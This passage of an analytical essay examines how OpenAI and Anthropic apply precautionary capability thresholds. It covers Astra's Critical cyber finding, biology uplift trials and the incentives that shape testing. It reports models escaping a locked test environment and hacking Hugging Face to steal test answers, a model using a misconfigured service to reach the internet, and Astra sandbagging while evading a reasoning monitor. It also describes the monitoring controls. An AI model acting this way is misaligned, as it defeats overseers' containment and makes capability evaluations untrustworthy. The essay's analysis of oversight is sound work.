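The dispute was therefore about whether "treating a model as High" means accepting every duty that comes with the level. OpenAI argued that one of the duties had a further condition. It did not argue that, because it had never found the model to be High, it owed none of the duties and had taken on some of them voluntarily. Altman's statement would have made that argument awkward.

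For that condition, OpenAI reversed the burden of proof. It treated the model as High in cyber because it could not rule the capability out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. It also admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the absence of autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. According to OpenAI's own system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard security tasks over tens of hours, which supports the objection. If OpenAI had applied the "cannot rule out" test to both abilities, it would probably have had to provide the safeguards.

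Penalties under SB 53 could reach millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and it does not appear to have announced a finding or a penalty since. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets SB 53 and European rules. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This may make it harder to argue in future that departing from the Preparedness Framework automatically breaks the law.

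The question of autonomy came up again in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

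Johnston and Calvin also thought the models had probably reached Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development. Johnston acknowledged that the definition's wording left room for doubt. One route to Critical requires working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the definition.

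### Astra: 25 days from doubt to finding

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It also said that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The finding was preliminary, and OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, as Help Net Security pointed out in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

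OpenAI did not halt development altogether, but it went well beyond its response to GPT-5.3-Codex. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, which included:

- isolated environments for testing, with restricted access to networks and tools
- stronger protection for the weights, including encryption
- monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, with staff able to interrupt it

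OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how these rules worked. Engineers had to design each network so that neither an intruder nor the model could reach the internet by breaking through a single barrier. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical boundary, it alerted the safety, security and research teams. They were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that staff would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements before proceeding, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

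Only part of this followed from the doubt about Astra. OpenAI had also stopped some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, and it would probably have tightened its research systems anyway. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until 28 August.

Four days later, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence came in three steps:

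1. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training.
2. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
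3. Experts set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that took effect when someone opened a web file and then ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to complete control.

The third step is much stronger evidence than a test score, because a working attack on a real, well-defended system shows directly that the model can do what the threshold describes. Complete control of an operating system also answers the doubt about severity that Johnston raised over the earlier models.

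The published evidence still falls somewhat short of the definition, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" and to attacks "without human intervention". OpenAI described two kinds of target and did not explain how much the experts guided the model. It presumably had more evidence than it published, and its framework allows it to judge from all its evidence. Classifying a model too high errs on the side of caution, so the gap matters less than it would if OpenAI were ruling the capability out.

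OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the doubt. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version was limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked requests to create attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced features first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to vetted defenders. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

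OpenAI already considered Astra's protections sufficient when it announced the finding, so the framework's rule on halting development stopped no work that the company had not already decided to pause. But OpenAI described individual measures, not the Critical standard they had to meet. For the weights, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Encryption makes a copied file useless to a thief without the key, though the key has to be available wherever the model runs. Outsiders can't tell which attackers these controls would stop, even for a model at the framework's highest level.

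### Why the doubt about biology lasted

In biology, by contrast, OpenAI was still treating its best model as High as a precaution more than thirteen months after it released ChatGPT agent. It wrote in the same system card that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

OpenAI could resolve the question about Astra quickly because software is easy to test. Experts can attack a browser on their own computer without harming anyone, and they know within hours or days whether the attack works. The Critical threshold is also easier to test because it describes what the model does by itself, whereas the High threshold for biology describes what a novice achieves with the model's help, which developers can test only by proxy.

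Some cyber thresholds are harder to settle than this one. Whether a model removes "bottlenecks to scaling" attacks depends on what attackers would do with it, which makes the question more like the biological one. OpenAI never announced that GPT-5.3-Codex had in fact reached High. By August, the company was describing GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed" at High, without mentioning precaution.

The quick answer on Astra was also that the dangerous capability was present, and a few successful attacks were enough to support it. If Astra had failed against the browser and the operating system, OpenAI would have had to decide how many more targets to try, and the doubt could have lasted much longer.

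In biology, OpenAI's own safety training made the doubt harder to resolve. OpenAI now publishes the indicative thresholds that METR asked for in 2025, and Astra exceeded three of the four. The threshold on the tacit-knowledge test was 80%. Astra answered 63% of the 60 questions correctly and declined to fully answer another 16. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score to 90%. The true score could be anywhere between 63% and 90%, so the test can't establish whether Astra is above the threshold. OpenAI may also retire two of the three tests that Astra passed, because models now score close to the maximum.

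Astra gave OpenAI another reason to be careful about ruling out dangerous capabilities. When testers told the model to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall, but concluded that if a model did this without being told to, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakens the findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, because they assume the model tried its best. It does not affect the cyber finding, because a model can't fake a working attack by underperforming.

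### A framework still under revision

OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the disputed wording on misalignment safeguards in a future version of its Preparedness Framework. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company was rewriting the document, much of which dates to 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by late November 2026, so it made the Astra decisions under the April 2025 text, with its gap on inconclusive tests.

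OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a statement of its approach dated 18 November, is the closest to a replacement. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Staff also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI said it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its standards.

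These reviews put more of the burden on showing that a model is safe, as Anthropic's policy did in 2025. Doubt about a model's behaviour can delay the model even if nobody has found that it crossed a threshold. But reviewers have to judge whether the protections are sufficient "for the model's capabilities and access", so they still need to decide what to assume when capability tests are inconclusive.

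OpenAI's longest reported halt that autumn followed an incident during training, not a finding that a model had reached a capability threshold. On 20 September, a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

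## Whether "cannot rule out" is a sound trigger

When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, working attacks settled the question within 25 days. It is still unclear whether the models of 2025 could help a novice make a biological weapon, so the decisions to protect those models have to be judged by their reasoning. That reasoning begins with the fact that a reassuring test result proves little.

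### What a clear result is worth

Suppose there is a 30% chance, before testing, that a new model has the dangerous capability. The developer's test flags 70% of the models that have it and clears 80% of the models that lack it. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 1,000 such models, 300 have the capability, and the test wrongly clears 90 of them, along with 560 of the other 700. So 90 of the 650 cleared models, or about 14%, have the capability.

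The clear result cut the estimated risk by more than half, but a one-in-seven chance is still far too high to rule the capability out. The table gives the same calculation for two other invented tests.

| Test | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models cleared | Chance of danger after a clear result | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 70% | 80% | 14% | 60% |
| More sensitive | 95% | 80% | 3% | 67% |
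| Saturated | 99% | 10% | 4% | 32% |

The saturated test resembles many of the biology benchmarks of 2025, on which nearly every leading model did well. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on one set of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A flag from the saturated test raises the estimate only from 30% to 32%. A developer whose tests are all like this has learned almost nothing about its model but can no longer show that the model is safe. Its decision then depends on its starting estimate and on what is at stake.

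Adding more tests helps less when the tests share weaknesses. If the errors of two rough tests were independent, a model cleared by both would have about a 6% chance of being dangerous. Most real biology tests consist of written questions and so share weaknesses, which would put the true figure somewhere between 6% and 14%.

### Weighing the two mistakes

A developer can protect a harmless model needlessly, or it can leave a dangerous one unprotected. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, H the harm the protections would avert if it does, and C their cost, including slower work and blocked research. The developer pays C either way but averts H only if the capability is there. The expected gain from activating the protections is therefore p × H − C, and activation is worthwhile when

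p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

If the harm averted is ten times the cost of the precaution, a probability above 10% is enough to justify it. Jared Kaplan's argument from the death toll of a pandemic was an informal version of this rule.

Estimating H is the hard part. Parry, Williams and colleagues offer one of the few numerical starting points in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The median was 0.7% in a follow-up survey that asked respondents to suppose a future trial had found that 25% of novices completed key laboratory tasks with AI models, compared with 5% without them.

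The extra 0.4 percentage points, applied to a $1 trillion loss, come to $4 billion a year, which we can treat very roughly as the expected yearly harm from a dangerous model that anyone can run without safeguards. Suppose a stolen copy would stay useful for five years, and stronger weight security would lower the chance of theft by one percentage point. The harm averted is then 5 × $4 billion × 1%, or $200 million. If the security costs $20 million, the developer should activate it whenever p exceeds 10%.

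The rough test left p at 14%, which makes the expected benefit $28 million, so the developer should activate the standards. If the more sensitive test had cleared the model, the expected benefit would have been about $5 million, and the developer could reasonably have decided not to activate them.

These conclusions depend on the estimate of harm. If the yearly harm were a tenth as large, the security would barely be worth its cost even if the model were certainly dangerous. The middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so nobody can apply the rule with much precision. The rule does show that a developer needs less evidence of danger to justify a cheap protection than an expensive one.

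### Why weight security comes first

The benefit in the example is large mostly because a thief could use the copy for five years. If the developer could end the harm after one year, the same protection would avert only $40 million. Then p would have to exceed 50% to justify the protection, so at 14% the developer should wait for better evidence.

Classifiers are closer to this second case. A developer that launches without them and later learns that its model is dangerous can switch them on for every customer the same day, but it can do nothing about a copy of the weights stolen in the meantime. Weight security therefore has to be in place before the developer knows whether its model is dangerous, and finding out can take a long time. Results from the main laboratory trial of mid-2025 models were published in February 2026, nine months after Anthropic had to decide about Claude Opus 4. METR,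 one of whose researchers helped run the trial, counted four new frontier models released during the trial.

METR proposed running such trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. It argued that a few months of elevated risk may be tolerable if the developer can tighten the safeguards on a closed model afterwards, but that the developer can't do this after a release that nobody can roll back. Theft of the model's weights has the same effect as such a release.

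The contrast between weights and classifiers is weaker in practice. Classifiers take months to build, so a developer can add them later only if it has already developed them. Patching a jailbreak also doesn't undo what someone has already learned from it. Anthropic also thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft, so jailbreaks could do more expected harm even if their harm lasted one year and a theft's lasted five.

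Open models also shorten how long a theft matters. OpenAI published gpt-oss less than four months after releasing o3, and a retrained version of gpt-oss matched o3 on average on SecureBio's biology questions. A thief who had taken o3 in April 2025 would have had a real advantage until gpt-oss came out and a much smaller one afterwards. The irreversibility argument is therefore most persuasive for models well ahead of anything the public can download. For a model only slightly ahead, the five years in the example could shrink to less than one.

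### The need for a standard of evidence

No finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, so "cannot rule out", taken literally, is true of every released language model. A trigger read that way would apply to all of them and wouldn't help a developer decide which models to protect.

The best reply is that ruling out a capability requires a stated level of confidence, not proof. Anthropic roughly followed this approach in 2025, when it judged Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× too close to its 2.8× limit, but not Sonnet 4's. The cost rule offers a principled way to choose such a limit, since the developer can treat the capability as ruled out once p falls below C ÷ H. But this works only if the developer sets the limit and the required margin before seeing the results. In 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published both the limit and the margin.

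Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show what a fuller standard could look like. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, defined in advance who counts as a non-expert (for biology, someone with at least one relevant college course but no completed degree), which stages of an attack a plan must cover, and how graders should score it. It assigned participants to three groups:

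- One group wrote plans using only public tools such as a search engine.
- Another group had the model from the start.
- The remaining group planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second.

The design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Uplift counts as "material" only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. The team confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although in the other fields graders sometimes rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's.

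Statistically significant uplift can show that a model is dangerous, but its absence does not show that the model is safe. Small studies rarely reach statistical significance, so under this criterion a developer improves its model's chances of passing by recruiting fewer people. To rule out a dangerous capability, the developer has to name the largest uplift it would accept and show that the whole plausible range lies below it. OpenAI's novice quiz on ChatGPT agent instead tested whether the effect was significantly above the chosen size.

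Even with a clear standard, the objection has become harder to answer. Leading models now do well on nearly all the quick tests, so a trigger based on those tests no longer distinguishes between them. The protections then become the default, as they did for Anthropic's later models.

### Whether the tests measure the danger

Ho and Berg examined whether eight developers' biology tests measured the risk of an amateur making a weapon. Question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests that Anthropic reported, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These benchmarks are the easiest tests to compare across companies, but some have little to do with what an attacker would face.

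ProtocolQA, for example, inserts artificial errors into published laboratory protocols and asks the model to find them. A real attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg thought another benchmark, WMDP, was closer to a science quiz. They found SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it asks about the practical knowledge that virologists pick up at work.

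Sceptics of AI-enabled bioterrorism raise two objections that none of these tests fully addresses. The first is that some laboratory skills are physical, and people acquire them only by practising. The second is that attackers need equipment and a place to work, which are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought both points valid but possibly overstated, since virologists do not seem to treat physical skill as the main obstacle, and many people already have access to laboratories.

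Despite their doubts about the tests, they thought Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These views are consistent, because benchmarks that measure nothing relevant can't show that a model is safe any more than they can show that it is dangerous.

This reply is limited because, if the tests give no information, the decision depends entirely on the starting estimate, and a sceptic may start at 2% instead of 30%. The disagreement is then about how hard the laboratory work is for a novice and how much a model changes that, both of which researchers can test directly.

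### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test. Active Site, a non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it from June to August 2025. Google weighed the trial's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic co-sponsored the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the funders had no authority over the design.

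The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no experience of laboratory biology. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models included the Claude Opus 4 series, o3, Gemini 2.5 and, from August, GPT-5, all without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

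The tasks used a harmless virus to model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with access to AI models completed all three (5.2% of that group), as did five people without access (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The model group finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers broke four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the model group had more successes than the internet group on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis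 after the trial, because low completion rates had left the planned comparison too weak, so it deserves less trust than a planned one.

The trial was much less sensitive than intended. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core sequence. So few people finished that, by their later calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

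### Whether the 2025 activations were mistaken

The trial is evidence that the danger was smaller than many people had feared. How strong that evidence is depends on how much help counts as dangerous. Nine people completed the core sequence, four of them with models. That exact split would occur about 25% of the time if the models made no difference, about 10% if they doubled the odds of success, and 4% if they tripled them.

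The trial's main result lowers the invented 30% probability of a dangerous capability to about 15% if "dangerous" means doubling the odds, and to between 6% and 7% if it means tripling them. With the 10% threshold from the earlier cost example, the developer would keep the protections in the first case and could drop them in the second. Most of the trial's other results, which this calculation leaves out, suggest that the models gave some help.

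The trial was in some ways easier than a real attack, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. But participants had at most 156 hours, whereas the attacker in Anthropic's policy has up to a year. They also may not have used the models as effectively as possible, since 40% of the model group never uploaded an image and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

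None of this was known when the companies acted. Anthropic later wrote that in its own small laboratory pilot, even participants with only the internet did surprisingly well. Outside experts did not foresee the result either. The median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core sequence. The virologists among them expected 30% and 40%. After learning the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

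The 2025 activations were therefore reasonable on the evidence available, and the trial does not show that they were mistaken. If the trial's results had come out in April 2025, the case for protecting Opus 4 would have been noticeably weaker, though probably still strong enough to justify protections as cheap as those in the example. By the time the results did come out, the companies had released stronger models, about which the trial provided little evidence.

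### Evidence since the trial

A reanalysis by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published in November 2026, gives a reason to expect more uplift from newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It focuses on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments before doing any laboratory work.

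Active Site recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the correct materials, but many of them requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right fragments and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people finished the task, which is about 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The 21% rate may therefore overstate how many people failed because they lacked practical skill. However, the people who chose correctly may have been more able in general, so the others might not have done as well even with correct advice.

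Choosing fragments is a computational task that a model can do, but the models of mid-2025 often got it wrong. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models' answers often "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This finding makes a larger effect plausible in a new trial, but doesn't measure that effect.

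Studies of computer-based tasks already show a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), infers from the two kinds of study that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

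Researchers disagree about how much protection that gap provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from SecureBio's laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so society should not count on inexperience to stop attackers. The trial supports them on growing cells, which over half of the internet group managed, but not on the full sequence, which almost nobody finished. Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected slow change. Their median prediction for the model group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030.

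Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning study that compared the help novices got from Reflection's new model, Beam, with the help they got from Kimi K3, whose weights are already public. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection said its laboratory trials were at an early stage.

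Money does not explain the delay in finding out whether a model has a dangerous capability. According to METR, the Active Site trial occupied four people for more than a year but cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench benchmark. That is a small price for the kind of evidence that could resolve a "cannot rule out" finding, if developers intend such findings to be temporary.

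### What precaution costs

Protections against biological misuse also obstruct biologists. Anthropic decided in August 2026 to cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, which implies that it had come to consider most of what it had been blocking safe enough to allow. Some of that work may have been medical research, and delays to medical research can also cause deaths.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this a general objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle, which tells regulators to act against any possible serious harm until someone proves an activity safe, gives no guidance. Regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle forbids the regulation as well as the activity. He thought people overlook this because they focus on vivid dangers and neglect the less visible risks of regulating. A terrorist attack with an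 engineered virus, for example, is easier to picture than the harm from a vaccine that arrives a year late.

Sunstein's critics replied that he had refuted only the crudest version of the precautionary principle. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version, which applies when decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, have relatively little to gain by taking the risk, and face a realistic outcome that they could not accept. Daniel Steel, another philosopher, added that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it restricts, so the principle can't justify a ban that could itself cause a catastrophe. Sunstein accepted a limited principle for catastrophic risks, provided that regulators also count the costs.

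The cost rule meets Sunstein's main objection because it counts blocked research and delayed medicine as costs of a precaution, so a developer that follows it will sometimes decide against one. Gardiner's conditions support weight security more strongly than the broader safeguards. Better protection of the weights costs money and slows staff down, but it doesn't make the model less useful to biologists, so a developer gains little by going without it. Broad biology classifiers are harder to defend under these conditions because a developer that goes without them gains a valuable model that can help infectious disease researchers.

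Classifiers can still be justified, but they therefore need stronger evidence or a narrower target. METR suggested that deploying safeguards early can help developers block fewer harmless questions, because they learn from customers which ones are being blocked. Anthropic has repeatedly narrowed its biology blocks, which is consistent with this, although outsiders have only the company's word that the narrower safeguards stop as many dangerous requests as the old ones did.

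## How the trigger changes what developers have reason to do

If developers must protect any model they cannot show lacks the dangerous capability, their cheapest choices change, starting with how thoroughly they test. In this invented example, protecting a model costs its developer $20 million, and there is a 30% chance that the model has the capability. A strong test costs $2 million and gives a correct, conclusive answer 90% of the time. A weak test costs almost nothing and does so 20% of the time. The table shows the developer's expected costs, including the test, under two rules.

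| Testing | Protect only after a rule-in | Protect unless there is a rule-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million |
| Weak test | $1.2 million | $17.2 million |
| Strong test | $7.4 million | $9.4 million |

If the developer has to protect a model only when it is proven dangerous, its cheapest choice is not to test, because the strong test has a 27% chance of triggering the $20 million cost of protection. If it has to protect every model it cannot clear, not testing costs the full $20 million. The strong test is then the cheapest choice, because it clears the model 63% of the time.

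Two model launches in 2025 fit this reasoning. Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company, which ran a trial with human participants before it launched Claude Opus 4. xAI had no finished framework and launched Grok 4 without publishing any tests. But this is weak evidence that the rule itself caused the difference, because a company that worries about biological weapons will probably both write a strict policy and test carefully.

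The rule removes the reward for an inconclusive test, but it also raises the reward for one that wrongly clears the model. A developer can get that result by not trying hard to draw out the model's abilities. A developer can also underestimate a model by accident. For example, tests of helpful-only versions alone would have underestimated gpt-5-thinking and o3 on one set of pathogen questions.

### Early protections and late doubts

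A developer bound by the rule cannot predict when a test will become inconclusive, so it has good reason to finish its protections before that happens. Anthropic's 2025 policy could have required it to delete weights it failed to secure, and the company tried out its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it needed them. OpenAI likewise applied early versions of its biological safeguards to o3.

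This incentive is only as strong as the penalty for being unprepared. xAI published its framework six weeks after releasing Grok 4 and does not appear to have suffered for it. Anthropic has since dropped its general pledge to pause.

A strong penalty gives an unprepared company a motive to keep quiet about its doubts. OpenAI's decisions between April and August 2025 fit this pattern. It classed o3 as below High when the company had only early versions of the protections, and gpt-oss as below High when a High rating would have prevented its release. It treated ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as High, and by then the protections were ready.

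Four decisions are too few to show a motive. If OpenAI had chosen two of the four models at random, its choices would have matched the readiness of its safeguards one time in six. OpenAI also had separate evidence that gpt-oss was somewhat weaker than o3. Astra is the best counterexample, because OpenAI declared its doubt before all work on the model met the new security requirements. But the attack on Hugging Face had already put the company under pressure, so the case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without that pressure.

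### Losing interest in the answer

Once a developer has built the protections and expects to need them for its next model, ruling out dangerous capability in the current one saves it very little. Suppose clearing the current model would now save $2 million instead of $20 million. The strong test still clears the model 63% of the time, so its expected saving is about $1.3 million, less than the test's price. The developer therefore has little reason to continue the careful testing that the rule encouraged before activation.

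Anthropic does not appear to have published a final determination for Opus 4, and it tested Opus 4.1 with automated evaluations alone. This was defensible because the protections were already in place and the company could learn more by testing whether its models were approaching ASL-4. It also supported Active Site's laboratory trial, which suggests it still had some interest in whether the protections were necessary.

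But other people need the answer too. Developers of open models need to know whether they can safely publish, and biologists still face safeguards that may be unnecessary. Anthropic later said that its uncertainty about biological risk had left it with a weak case for persuading others to act. Because the developer pays for the test while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company, it will tend to test less than would be best for everyone.

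### Changing the standard before it applies

When a company expects to reach its own threshold soon, it knows which requirements will be expensive and can revise them. Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders covered by its security standard eight days before it launched Opus 4. Google DeepMind said it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached its biological threshold, and redefined that threshold seven weeks later.

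This timing can also be innocent, because companies read their standards most closely when they are about to apply them, and that is when they find clauses that are unclear or do little good. Outsiders can rarely tell the two motives apart. A company could avoid suspicion by applying the old wording to any model it has already started testing and the new wording only to later ones. It could still learn from experience, but it would gain nothing by weakening a requirement at the last minute.

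### "Treated as" and the promise to define ASL-4

A company that treats a model as dangerous only as a precaution can later argue that it never owed the duties that come with a firm finding. A dispute of this kind arose over Anthropic's promise, in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On the day Opus 4 launched, the journalist Garrison Lovely charged in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company may have abandoned that promise.

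Anthropic originally promised to define both capability thresholds for ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations" before it trained ASL-3 models. The policy in force in May 2025 had high-level thresholds but not the detailed evaluations.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated". The spokesperson said that, after a revision in October 2024, the levels now referred to sets of safety measures and the company no longer had to define future levels in advance. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. It also disputed that it could change its commitments at any time, because changes need the board's approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

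Lovely complained that the main version history did not mention the dropped promise. He later clarified that a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did discuss it. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but in a place where few people would look.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Lovely reposted the article, raised another possible defence, that Anthropic might not have technically broken the promise because it had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the threshold. Anthropic did not make this argument in its replies to Lovely. The argument is defensible if "reach ASL-3" means having a model known to be dangerous.

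But the argument is a poor fit for the promise's purpose. Anthropic had promised to describe the next danger level before it trained a model at the current one, and a company that cannot rule out ASL-3 may already have trained an ASL-3 model. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic also had to "act as though" a model it could not clear had passed the threshold. The missing definition mattered six months later, when Opus 4.5 made the next weapons threshold harder to rule out and Anthropic had still not clearly defined the protections that threshold would require.

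OpenAI argued more narrowly, about GPT-5.3-Codex, that one of the duties attached to High cyber capability applied only if a further condition was met. In both cases, the company and its critics disagreed about what the precaution included. Companies could prevent such disputes by listing the duties they accept when they activate a standard.

Abolishing the halfway category would probably be a mistake. If every precaution brought all the consequences of a firm finding, a company with inconclusive test results would have more reason to claim its model was safe.

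### Why weight security is easy to claim

Outsiders cannot lawfully test a developer's weight security without permission, so a company with weak security can publish the same claims as one with strong security. In 2025, for example, xAI could claim protection against any motivated non-state thief without giving evidence.

A record without thefts is only weak evidence that a company's security is strong. Suppose that weak security allows a theft in 10% of years and strong security in 1%, and that an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have either. After a year without a theft, the outsider should still put the chance of weak security at about 48%, and after five years at about 38%. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because some thefts may go unnoticed.

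Companies get more public credit for safeguards that outsiders can measure, such as classifiers that anyone with an account can try to defeat.

Developers have a commercial reason to protect their weights, which are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors, but this reason weakens as a model ages. A two-year-old model may be worth little to a competitor and still help a novice with virology, so commercial interest alone would lead a company to protect old weights less than the danger warrants.

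### When a rival is less careful

Protections cost money and slow a developer down, so a company that adopts them may lose ground to one that doesn't. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The adjustment has three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
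- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is sound if the rival has published its weights, because a thief who can download an equally dangerous model gains little by stealing another. But a rival's closed model with poor classifiers is not a good reason to relax weight security. People can misuse the rival's service, but the rival can still fix it, whereas nobody can recall a stolen copy of OpenAI's weights.

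The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it sets the minimum only slightly above whatever the least careful developer does. It is also hard to apply to weight security, because OpenAI cannot see how well a rival protects its weights, and outsiders have the same problem with OpenAI.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. It still took the precaution of treating ChatGPT agent as High eight days after xAI launched Grok 4 with no published safety testing.

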